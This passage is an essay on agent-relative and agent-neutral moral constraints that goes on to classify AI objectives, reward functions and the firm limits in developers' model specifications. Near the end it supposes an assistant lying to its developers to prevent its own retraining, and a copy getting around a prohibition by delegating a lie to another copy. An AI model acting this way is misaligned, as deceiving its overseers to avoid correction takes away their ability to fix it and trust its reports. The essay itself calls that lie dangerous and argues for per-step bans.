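A deontologist could combine the last two, so that people must never commit a preventive killing themselves but must otherwise prevent as many as they can. A bystander would then have to intervene, as Dougherty wants. But the part that forbids *you* to kill would still be agent-relative.

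Hammerton also argues more generally that if everyone has the aim that no innocent person is killed, then as soon as an innocent person is killed, everyone has failed to the same degree. So one person can never fail in order to let others succeed. A constraint needs this to be possible, since it forbids a person to fail even when her failure would let several others succeed. But the argument depends on aims staying the same over time, so it does not rule out Broome's example, in which someone can fail today so that others succeed next month.

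### A shared ranking without additivity

Dougherty's second proposal concerns the value of outcomes and does not use the word "ensure". He suggests that an outcome in which one killing prevents two others might be impersonally worse, other things equal, than an outcome in which those two occur. A consequentialist who believes this will refuse to kill in Mafia, even though her theory ranks outcomes the same way for everyone.

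Suppose such a ranking gives an ordinary killing a badness of 1, and gives a killing that prevents others a badness 1 greater than the total for the killings it prevents. If Franz murders someone to stop Hans and Jens from committing one ordinary murder each, his murder has a badness of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while theirs would have totaled 2. So Franz must not murder, and neither may Hans or Jens when they face the same choice.

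Both versions of the earlier derivation assumed that a murder is equally bad whatever the murderer's reason for it. This ranking drops that assumption, as Cullity said a shared ranking could, so a murder no longer has a fixed badness that can be added to the badness of other murders. For instance, the outcome in which only Hans murders has a badness of 1 if he murders for money and 3 if he murders to stop the other two. As a result, the comparisons no longer form a circle.

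The ranking also works for Tom and Mary. If each of them is about to kill to prevent two ordinary killings, their killings count 3 each, and yours, which would prevent theirs, would count 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The four killings they would have prevented would then happen too, so the total would be 11 if you kill and 6 if you don't.

The ranking even forbids Franz to murder one person on Monday to avoid murdering two on Friday. It needs no index to times to do this, because it does not depend on who would commit the later murders. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, thinks that such views give the wrong verdicts when all the violations would be the agent's own. That seems right when the violations are broken promises to one friend, but it is less clear when they are murders.

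A more serious problem is that the principle makes a killing worse the more killings it prevents. On these numbers, a murder for money counts 1 and a murder that prevents ten others counts 11. Suppose a police officer can stop only one of these murderers. If she stops the one who is killing for money, there will be one murder, with a badness of 11. If she stops the other, there will be eleven ordinary murders, also with a total badness of 11, so she has no reason to prefer the first outcome. Dougherty does not think his principle about value is correct, only that it is not "off the wall". He credits Caspar Hare with the idea that agent-neutral consequentialists can accept constraints. Hare finds such a principle implausible and would instead give special weight to the acts that make the difference between two outcomes.

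Dougherty calls the resulting theory a borderline case of consequentialism. He suggests treating consequentialism as a historical tradition that began with the classical utilitarians and continued through Moore, rather than looking for a sharp boundary. Theories in this tradition typically require maximising the good, give everyone the same ends and imply that you should kill in the Mafia case.

Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, adapts from Brown a case that no shared ranking can handle. If Mary does not murder, John will, and if John does not murder, Mary will. Only two outcomes are possible. If the one in which Mary murders ranks higher, Mary ought to murder, and if the other ranks higher, John ought to. If they rank equally, each is permitted to murder. But the constraint forbids each of them to murder, and on the numbers above, that would require each murder to be worse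 than the other.

Such a case may not be possible, since it seems that both people could refrain if their choices are independent. Ryan Cox and Hammerton raise this doubt in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) about a similar example in which two parents cannot both avoid neglecting a child, though they think a modified version avoids the problem.

### What bystanders should want

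Kieran Setiya gives that example in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018), where he argues that agent-neutral consequentialists need not kill one person to prevent more killings. He defines consequentialism as two claims, which Richard Yetter Chappell quotes in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017). The first is that you should choose an act whose consequences you should prefer to those of every alternative. The second is that the consequences you should prefer do not depend on which of the people involved you are. If everyone, including bystanders, should prefer that you refuse in Mafia, you can accept both claims and still refuse.

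Chappell finds Setiya's definition both too strong and too weak, but he agrees with Setiya about what bystanders should hope for. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), he considers a bystander who shouts "Push!" at someone who could save five people by killing one. If pushing is wrong, it seems strange to say the bystander is right to hope for it.

On the simplest agent-relative ranking, however, the bystander should hope that you kill, even though you must not, because your killing counts 1 for her and so does each killing it prevents. The simplest ranking differs from Dougherty's in this respect, but the difference does not show that constraints are agent-neutral. Someone who agrees with Chappell could keep the agent-relative ranking and add that preventive killings are especially bad for everyone.

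Cox and Hammerton reply in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* that Setiya's account misses some features of constraints. They suggest that an agent's neutral reason for preferring an outcome can derive from her agent-relative reason. In Mafia, this would mean you should prefer to refuse because you must not kill, rather than the other way round. Portmore points out in *Consequentializing Constraints* that even Setiya thinks each of us should, other things equal, prefer someone else breaking a promise to breaking one ourselves. That preference is agent-relative, so Setiya's approach does not extend easily from killing to promises.

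### The inviolability of victims

Frances Kamm argues that constraints can be agent-neutral. She holds that a constraint is not agent-relative if its explanation starts from the victim, as with the victim's right not to be killed, rather than from the agent, as with the importance of never intending evil.

Hammerton answers that this confuses a rule with its rationale. "Do not kill innocent people" gives Alfred and Sita different aims, whether the rule is justified by their own integrity or by the inviolability of the people they might kill.

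Kamm also suggests that inviolability is an agent-neutral value. McNaughton and Rawling's consequentialist would ask why, in that case, you should not violate one person to protect two others. Kamm answers that inviolability is a status people already have, rather than a result of anyone's acts. The gangsters would wrong the two strangers by killing them, but would not take away their status as people whom it is wrong to kill. Killing a third person to save them would not make anyone more inviolable, so our duty is to respect this status rather than produce more of it.

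Hammerton finds this reasonable but denies that it makes the constraint agent-neutral. Even if the value is the same for everyone, each person has to honour it in her own acts, so people's aims differ.

This reply seems right, and it weakens the charge that agent-relative constraints are about keeping oneself morally pure. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, argues that my truthfulness is as valuable as yours, but that we are accountable for different things. If I could stop other people from lying only by lying myself, their lies would not count against me.

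Others still hope for an agent-neutral theory along Kamm's lines. Bruns (2021) calls people "hyperinviolable" and describes deontology as an agent-neutral theory that puts our moral standing before the importance of what might happen to us. By Parfit's definition, though, the theory is agent-relative if it requires each person to respect others' standing in her own acts.

### Outcomes described in the first person

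Nathan Howard (not the Christopher Howard who wrote "Consequentialists Must Kill") keeps a single ranking but changes what it ranks. In *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, he starts from the idea that you should do whatever has the best *expected* outcome, which depends on how you think about the possible outcomes. Lois Lane has enough battery for one phone call and needs someone to save the world from aliens. She does not know that Clark Kent is Superman. She values Superman's arrival at 10 and Clark's at 1, and is 99% sure that whoever she calls will be the one who comes:

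| Call | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Superman | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91 |
| Clark Kent | 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09 |

Lois should call Superman rather than Clark Kent, although the same man would come either way. Howard concludes that outcomes can differ in value just because the agent thinks of them differently.

He then applies this to the word "I". Franz can think of a murder he might commit as "I murder", but nobody else can think of Franz's murder that way. Howard therefore treats "I murder", as Franz thinks it, as an outcome that only Franz can choose. He ranks every outcome of this kind below the outcomes in which two other people murder. Franz, Hans and Jens must then all refuse. The comparisons no longer conflict, because no two men's choices share an outcome in which one of them murders alone.

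The same reasoning applies to Mary and John. Mary chooses between "I murder" and "John murders", while John chooses between "I murder" and "Mary murders". If "I murder" always ranks lower, both must refrain. This requires a murder to be worse when the murderer thinks of it in the first person than when a bystander thinks of the same murder. Howard grants that this is odd, but he argues that every theory with constraints gives special importance to the difference between oneself and others.

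Howard contrasts his view with agent-relative consequentialism, which lets the *evaluation* of an outcome vary from person to person. He lets the *outcome* vary instead. He can therefore use "good" in its ordinary sense, which matters to anyone who finds "good relative to Franz" obscure. It matters much less to Dreier, because the theory still gives Franz and Hans different aims. The aim "that I do not murder" is about Franz when Franz has it and about Hans when Hans has it. Howard thinks that the deepest division in ethics is between theories that take the agent's point of view and theories that take the point of view of the universe, which is quite close to Dreier's division.

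### Whether nearly every theory has a neutral ranking

Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, present a more sweeping challenge, a proof that an agent-neutral ranking can represent nearly any moral theory. The proof assumes, among other things, that "better than" is transitive and that consequentialists maximise. Nair, in *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, describes its assumptions as relatively uncontroversial. Their result implies that consequentialists can accept constraints.

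Like Howard, Oddie and Milne make use of expected value. A small example shows how much freedom this gives. Suppose that everyone ranks outcomes only by how many of Franz, Hans and Jens commit a murder. No murders count 0 for badness, one counts 1, two count 2, and three count 20. If Franz murders, he will probably stop the other two, but there is a one-in-ten chance that they will murder anyway. If he refuses, they will probably murder, but there is a one-in-ten chance that they will not:

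| Franz's choice | Nine times in ten | One time in ten | Expected badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | Only Franz murders (1) | All three murder (20) | 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 |
| Refuse | Hans and Jens murder (2) | Nobody murders (0) | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 |

Franz must refuse, and Hans and Jens must also refuse if they face the same odds. All three share one ranking, in which more murders are always worse. The earlier contradiction doesn't arise here, because it depended on each man knowing for certain what his choice would lead to.

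The ranking is contrived. If the chance of the unlikely result were one in a thousand, three murders would have to count more than 999, and if there were no such chance, no number would be high enough.

Even so, this is awkward for Dreier, who argued that having a ranking cannot distinguish plausible theories from one another if all of them have one. By the same reasoning, having an *agent-neutral* ranking does not distinguish most of them if nearly all of them have one.

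Dreier could point to the exceptions, which show that his division is not completely empty. No shared ranking can forbid both Mary and John to murder, or match what the two egoists in the coin game ought to do. He could also object that the number 20 does not reflect what anyone ought to prefer. But then he would have to show that a deontologist's agent-relative ranking does reflect what people ought to prefer, and he could no longer assume that every plausible theory has a suitable ranking.

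The simplest reply is that "do not murder" gives Franz and Hans different aims, no matter which ranking yields the same verdicts. But Dreier cannot give this reply if, as he claimed in 2011, only a moral theory's verdicts matter.

### Nair's defence of the dividing line

Nair thinks that constraints do separate consequentialists from their opponents, but philosophers have misunderstood how. He calls a dividing line *deep* if it conflicts with the idea that you may always do what has the best outcome. Permissions to pursue your own projects mark only a *shallow* line, because you may still do what is best. The argument about Mary and John also yields only a shallow line. A consequentialist can rank the two outcomes equally and permit both people to murder, and so never forbids anyone to bring about the best outcome.

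Nair points out that the logic of "better than" can never establish a deep line by itself, because ranking all outcomes equally is always consistent with that logic. One needs a further principle about value, and he proposes *Unanimity*, the principle that if everyone ought to prefer one outcome to another, the first is better. He argues that, with this principle, constraints in cases like the prisoner's dilemma mark a deep line.

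Here is a simple case of that kind. Suppose that Franz and Hans will each murder two people on Friday unless the other man murders someone on Monday. On each man's ranking, his own murders count 10 each for badness and the other man's count 1 each:

| What they do on Monday | Total murders | Badness for Franz | Badness for Hans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 4 | 20 + 2 = 22 | 2 + 20 = 22 |
| Franz refuses, Hans murders | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
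| Franz murders, Hans refuses | 3 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Both murder | 2 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

Each man must refuse to murder on Monday, whatever the other does. But both men should prefer the outcome in which both murder to the one in which both refuse, and so should a bystander who wants as few murders as possible. By Unanimity, the outcome in which both murder is better.

Suppose a consequentialist tries to reproduce the constraint with a shared ranking of outcomes. Hans must refuse when Franz refuses, so both refusing must be better than only Hans murdering. Franz must refuse when Hans murders, so only Hans murdering must be better than both murdering. By transitivity, both refusing is better than both murdering, which contradicts Unanimity. A consequentialist who accepts Unanimity must therefore rank murdering above refusing in at least one of these choices, and in that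 choice the constraint forbids the act with the better outcome.

The argument does not show that a shared ranking is impossible. If we weight preventive murders as Dougherty suggests, each Monday murder counts 3 and each Friday murder counts 1. The total is 4 if both men refuse, 5 if one murders on Monday, and 6 if both do, so both must refuse. Unanimity is no obstacle if everyone ought to share this ranking, but then everyone, including the bystander, ought to prefer four murders to two.

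Nair's argument assumes that constraints arise only where people ought to have different preferences. Four years after Nair first gave the argument, Setiya rejected that assumption. Howard lists Nair among the philosophers his own theory refutes. On Howard's view, "I murder", as Franz thinks it, is not an outcome that Hans can choose, so the two men do not choose between the same outcomes. Nair admits that he has no quick argument for Unanimity, though he finds it quite plausible.

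Most people would probably wish, as the bystander does, for two murders rather than four, especially since Franz and Hans would each murder fewer people. If that wish is reasonable, a theory that tells both men to refuse on Monday has to give them aims that the bystander does not share.

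## Classifying the objectives of AI systems

Just as moral theories give people aims, engineers give machines aims, often through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to each step the agent takes. Training produces a *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in each situation.

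*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews attempts to train ethical agents in this way and sorts them by moral theory. Most of the papers did not name a theory, so the reviewers labelled a system deontological if its designers had codified social norms, even if the agent then optimised a utility function. They labelled it consequentialist if the paper did not explicitly mention codified rules or norms. About a dozen papers received each of these two labels, and others went under virtue ethics or "human expert values".

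The labels separate systems that look alike. In one team's "public civility game", rubbish blocks an agent's way, and the agent has to learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. The reviewers labelled two of the team's papers on this game consequentialist and two deontological. A second group of papers, on sharing resources, measured success by how well a community supported all its members. Agents trained to raise that measure would all have the same aim, yet the reviewers labelled some of these papers consequentialist, some deontological and some virtue ethics.

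A reward function does not show which label is right, because every agent trained this way maximises something, including those the reviewers called deontological. Codified norms do not settle the matter either, since a norm might be "drop no rubbish yourself" or "keep the streets clean". A reward can also depend on almost anything. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the reward depends on the current state, the act and the resulting state, so a designer can penalise an act whatever it leads to. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, but a state can include a record of what the agent has done. Philosophers do the same when they count an act as part of its outcome.

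Dreier's question for classifying moral theories also applies to machines. We can ask whether a second agent with the same objective would have the same aim as the first. The answer depends on whose acts or interests the objective refers to.

### Two assistants

Suppose assistant A can tell one lie that will stop assistant B from telling three. Each assistant has its own user. Each of B's lies would cost A's user £100, while A's lie would cost A's user nothing. The table shows how A would score under three objectives that a designer might give to both assistants:

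| Objective | A lies once | A refuses and B lies three times | A should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose a point for every lie that anyone tells | −1 | −3 | lie |
| Lose a point for every lie you tell yourself | −1 | 0 | refuse |
| Serve your own user (scored in pounds) | 0 | −300 | lie |

All three objectives require A to maximise a number. The first is agent-neutral because it gives A and B the common aim of minimising the total number of lies. The other two are agent-relative. The penalty on one's own lies gives A the aim that A not lie and B the aim that B not lie, and "serve your own user" gives the two assistants different people to serve.

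Only the penalty on one's own lies resembles a constraint. Under it, A should refuse to lie even to stop B from telling three hundred lies. The objective "serve your own user" does not forbid any type of act. If three lies by A were the best way to protect its user from one lie by B, A should tell all three. This objective is like egoism on someone else's behalf, and Dreier's division classes both egoism and constraints as agent-relative. So a developer who knows only that an objective is agent-relative does not know whether it will restrain the assistant.

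A penalty is also usually just one part of the reward. If A lost one point for lying but gained five for finishing a task that way, A would lie. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the team behind the civility game, avoid such trade-offs by using several reward functions in a fixed order, each with lexical priority over the next. Knoks and Slavkovik like using several functions because moral reasons come in different kinds, which a single number hides. But they object to the fixed order, because saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, while in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

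Giving the avoidance of lies priority over all other goals makes an AI system's objective stricter, but whether the objective is agent-relative depends on whose lies it counts. If it counts only system A's own lies, it is agent-relative, and A will refuse to lie however useful the lie would be. If it counts everyone's lies, it is agent-neutral, and A will lie to prevent lies by another agent, B, however much this harms A's user.

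Training may not reveal which of these objectives an agent has learned. If A is the only agent in its training environment that can lie, a penalty on all lies and a penalty on its own lies will give the same score to everything it does. In a real example, Noothigattu and colleagues, whose work Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, trained an agent to play Pac-Man well without eating ghosts. Nobody else in Pac-Man eats ghosts, so the agent's play fits "do not eat ghosts" and "let as few ghosts as possible be eaten" equally well. The two objectives would require different play only if a second player joined the game. To find out which one a system has learned, developers would need to test it in cases like Mafia, where breaking a rule once prevents others from breaking it more often.

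### One lie now or two later

Now suppose that B is not involved, and A faces the same choice Franz faced on Monday. A user will pressure A into lying twice on Friday unless A ends the conversation today with a lie. If A loses a point for each of its own lies and the points add up, A loses one point by lying today and two by refusing, so it should lie today.

An agent with full control over its future conduct would not face this choice, because it could tell the truth on both days. The problem arises when an agent can predict that it will give in later, or when every reply available to it on Friday will be false.

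Knoks and Slavkovik explain why penalties can work like this. Rewards come in degrees, but right and wrong do not, so a penalty makes an act bad to some degree without making it wrong. Whether the agent ought to do the act depends on the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected total reward, and that policy can include penalized acts. A summed penalty therefore gives A the aim of telling few lies over its lifetime rather than the aim of not lying now.

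A ban on lying that applies at every step requires A to refuse to lie today, whatever will happen on Friday, and to refuse again on Friday. The ban is time-relative as well as agent-relative. A designer can impose it by removing lies from the agent's available acts at each step, as long as some other act is always available. This approach seems to be rare. Vishwanath and colleagues list 22 papers that modified the reward function and one that modified the set of available acts.

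Discounting differs from time-relativity, though the two can look alike. According to Makarova and Abbas, the most common measure of total reward gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose each day's rewards count for 99% as much as those of the day before. Two lies told *t* days from now then reduce the total by 2 × 0.99<sup>*t*</sup> points, which is more than one point if *t* is 68 or less. A should therefore lie today to avoid telling two lies 68 days from now, but not to avoid telling two lies 69 days from now. Three lies on day 69 would again outweigh one lie today. A uses the same ranking throughout, on which earlier lies count for more, so avoiding enough later lies can always justify one now.

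### Norms outside the reward

Makarova and Abbas keep norms out of the reward. In their system, the reward encodes the agent's mission, and designers write the norms as a formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

V<sub>π</sub>(*s*) = E<sub>π</sub>[Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup> R(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

among the policies that satisfy the formula. Here R(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the reward at step *t*, γ is the discount factor (0.99 in the example above), and E<sub>π</sub> is the expected value when the agent follows π from the starting state *s*. Makarova and Abbas prove that their algorithm reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best acceptable policy overall.

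One of their examples is a home-care robot that has to remind someone to take medication, help with the shower and make breakfast, all as quickly as possible. The fastest order might break social norms. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days. They argue that a reward that balances all of this would be hard to design, and that a formula is a better way to state it.

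Under the reviewers' rule, such a robot would be deontological because its designers codified norms. But Makarova and Abbas use a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, in which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally, meaning with the highest expected value. They say that the norm therefore has its own implicit reward, separate from the explicit reward for the mission, which makes the obligation already what philosophers call consequentialized.

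A formula of this kind can be agent-relative or agent-neutral. Makarova and Abbas's language has an operator for "always", so a designer could write "always, A does not lie" or "always, nobody lies". In the first example, where one lie by A would prevent three by B, the formula about A requires A not to lie. No policy can satisfy the formula about everyone, because somebody will lie whatever A does. The reading of Dougherty's rule on which everyone must guarantee that no one kills has the same defect.

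An "always" formula also differs slightly from a ban at every step. Makarova and Abbas judge a policy as a whole, accepting it if the formula holds from the starting state. Suppose that if A does not lie today, every reply open to it on Friday will be false. Then every policy includes a lie and none satisfies "always, A does not lie", so the formula does not favour refusing to lie today, whereas a ban at every step does.

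### What a reward function cannot express

Makarova and Abbas report that a single numerical reward cannot capture some common goals. They credit this finding partly to researchers who had earlier argued for using standard reinforcement learning to resolve ethical dilemmas.

A small example shows how a goal can escape a reward function. Every day an assistant answers one question from Ana and one from Ben. It may give both of them brief answers or both of them detailed ones, but it must treat them alike. Suppose the reward for each answer depends only on who asked and whether the answer was brief or detailed. Write A<sub>b</sub> and A<sub>d</sub> for the rewards for giving Ana a brief or a detailed answer, and B<sub>b</sub> and B<sub>d</sub> for the same with Ben. Then

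(A<sub>b</sub> + B<sub>b</sub>) + (A<sub>d</sub> + B<sub>d</sub>) = (A<sub>b</sub> + B<sub>d</sub>) + (A<sub>d</sub> + B<sub>b</sub>).

The left side adds up the scores of the two policies that treat Ana and Ben alike, and the right side adds up the scores of the two that do not. If the equal policies both had the top score and the unequal ones scored less, the left side would be larger. So no such reward makes the two equal policies, and only those, best.

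The designer can solve this by adding Ana's answer to the state, so that the reward for answering Ben can depend on it. But this brings back the triviality worry, because a reward that can depend on everything the agent has done can be made to fit almost any pattern of behaviour.

The reward function in the example could not express a requirement about how two acts fit together. Dreier's division does not depend on this limit, because a reward function can penalise A's own lies as easily as everyone's and so can express both agent-relative and agent-neutral objectives.

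Reward functions also cannot express moral dilemmas because, as with complete rankings, at least one of finitely many policies ranks highest. A deontic formula can express a dilemma, since there may be no policy that satisfies it.

A moral view can be implausible even if a reward function can express it. In "Cake or Death", an example by Abel and colleagues, an agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake three people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns one point if it is the ethical act, and killing earns three if it is. The best policy is to ask first and then do whichever is ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, if the reward defines what is moral, killing the three people is right in the case where killing is rewarded.

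### The firm limits that developers set

The companies that make the leading language models also describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Both companies rely partly on the model's judgement but set firm limits.

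Anthropic reserves "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviours in which Claude should never engage. Fortune (2026) gives the example of never providing meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. This constraint restricts Claude's own conduct, whereas a rule to minimise bioweapons attacks would set an outcome to bring about, and could require Claude to assist with one attack to prevent two. Anthropic does not use Dreier's terms, but on his division the constraint is agent-relative, because the same rule would give another company's model an aim about that model's own conduct. The word "never" also suggests that the ban applies on every occasion, rather than requiring Claude to keep its lifetime total of violations low.

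In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the highest authority to "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override. These are mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the chain of command (the order of priority among instructions). If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. This default makes sense for prohibitions, since doing nothing rarely breaks one. It would make much less sense if the model aimed to minimise catastrophes, because doing nothing might then be the worst option.

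The same version also contains "red-line principles", some of which are harder to classify. One is that humanity should control how AI is used, which describes an outcome. But OpenAI then commits to not letting its models be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. That commitment restricts OpenAI's conduct, so the agent it refers to is the company.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec organises the guidance around five values, one of which is harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec describes minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. On that description, the model has to consider the effects of its own actions, but it is not told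 to cross a boundary whenever doing so would reduce harm overall. The name "harm minimisation", though, suggests an agent-neutral aim, that there be as little harm as possible from any source.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found the red lines unchanged. He describes OpenAI's values as deontological principles and rules of action, and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The companies do guide their models differently, but their firm limits are mostly on the same side of the agent-relative/agent-neutral division, which concerns whose acts the limits refer to.

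Much of the rest of the Model Spec resembles "serve your own user". OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, so two copies of a model that work for different people have different aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity, the most obvious agent-neutral aim, as the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. Rule-consequentialists likewise justify agent-relative rules by an impersonal purpose.

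### Whose acts count as a model's own

Franz is one person, so it is clear which murders are his. A language model can run as thousands of copies at once, and it is less clear which lies are its own. Suppose that A and B, from the first example, are copies of the same model, and that each loses a point for every lie of its own:

| What "own" covers | A lies once | A refuses and B lies three times | A should |
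|---|---|---|---|
| Only the copy that is acting | −1 | 0 | refuse |
| Every copy of the model | −1 | −3 | lie |

If "own" covers every copy, all the copies share the aim of having their model tell as few lies as possible. The objective is then agent-neutral among the copies and agent-relative only in comparison with other models. If every assistant ran on the same model, the objective would be no different from a penalty on all lies.

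The same question arises about later versions of a model. Suppose A expects that if it is honest today, its developers will retrain it into a version that lies more often. If the later version's lies count as A's own and the penalties for each lie are summed, A should lie today to prevent the retraining. That lie would also be dangerous, because it would deceive the people responsible for correcting A. A ban on lying that applies to each copy at each step avoids both problems, because preventing lies by another copy or a later version would not justify lying now.

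OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec describes root-level instructions as fixed rules that apply to all model instances. This could mean that each instance must follow the rules itself, or that the instances must together minimize violations. The first reading is more natural because most of the rules are prohibitions and the default is inaction.

But if "own" is read narrowly, A could get around the prohibition by asking B to lie on its behalf. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version has a new note that the model should not circumvent prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. Such a rule makes A responsible for lies it arranges, but not for lies B decides to tell on its own. That seems the right limit if the prohibition is to work as a constraint. A may still have reason to prevent B's lies by honest means, such as warning B's user, but that reason would have to come from another part of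 its objective.
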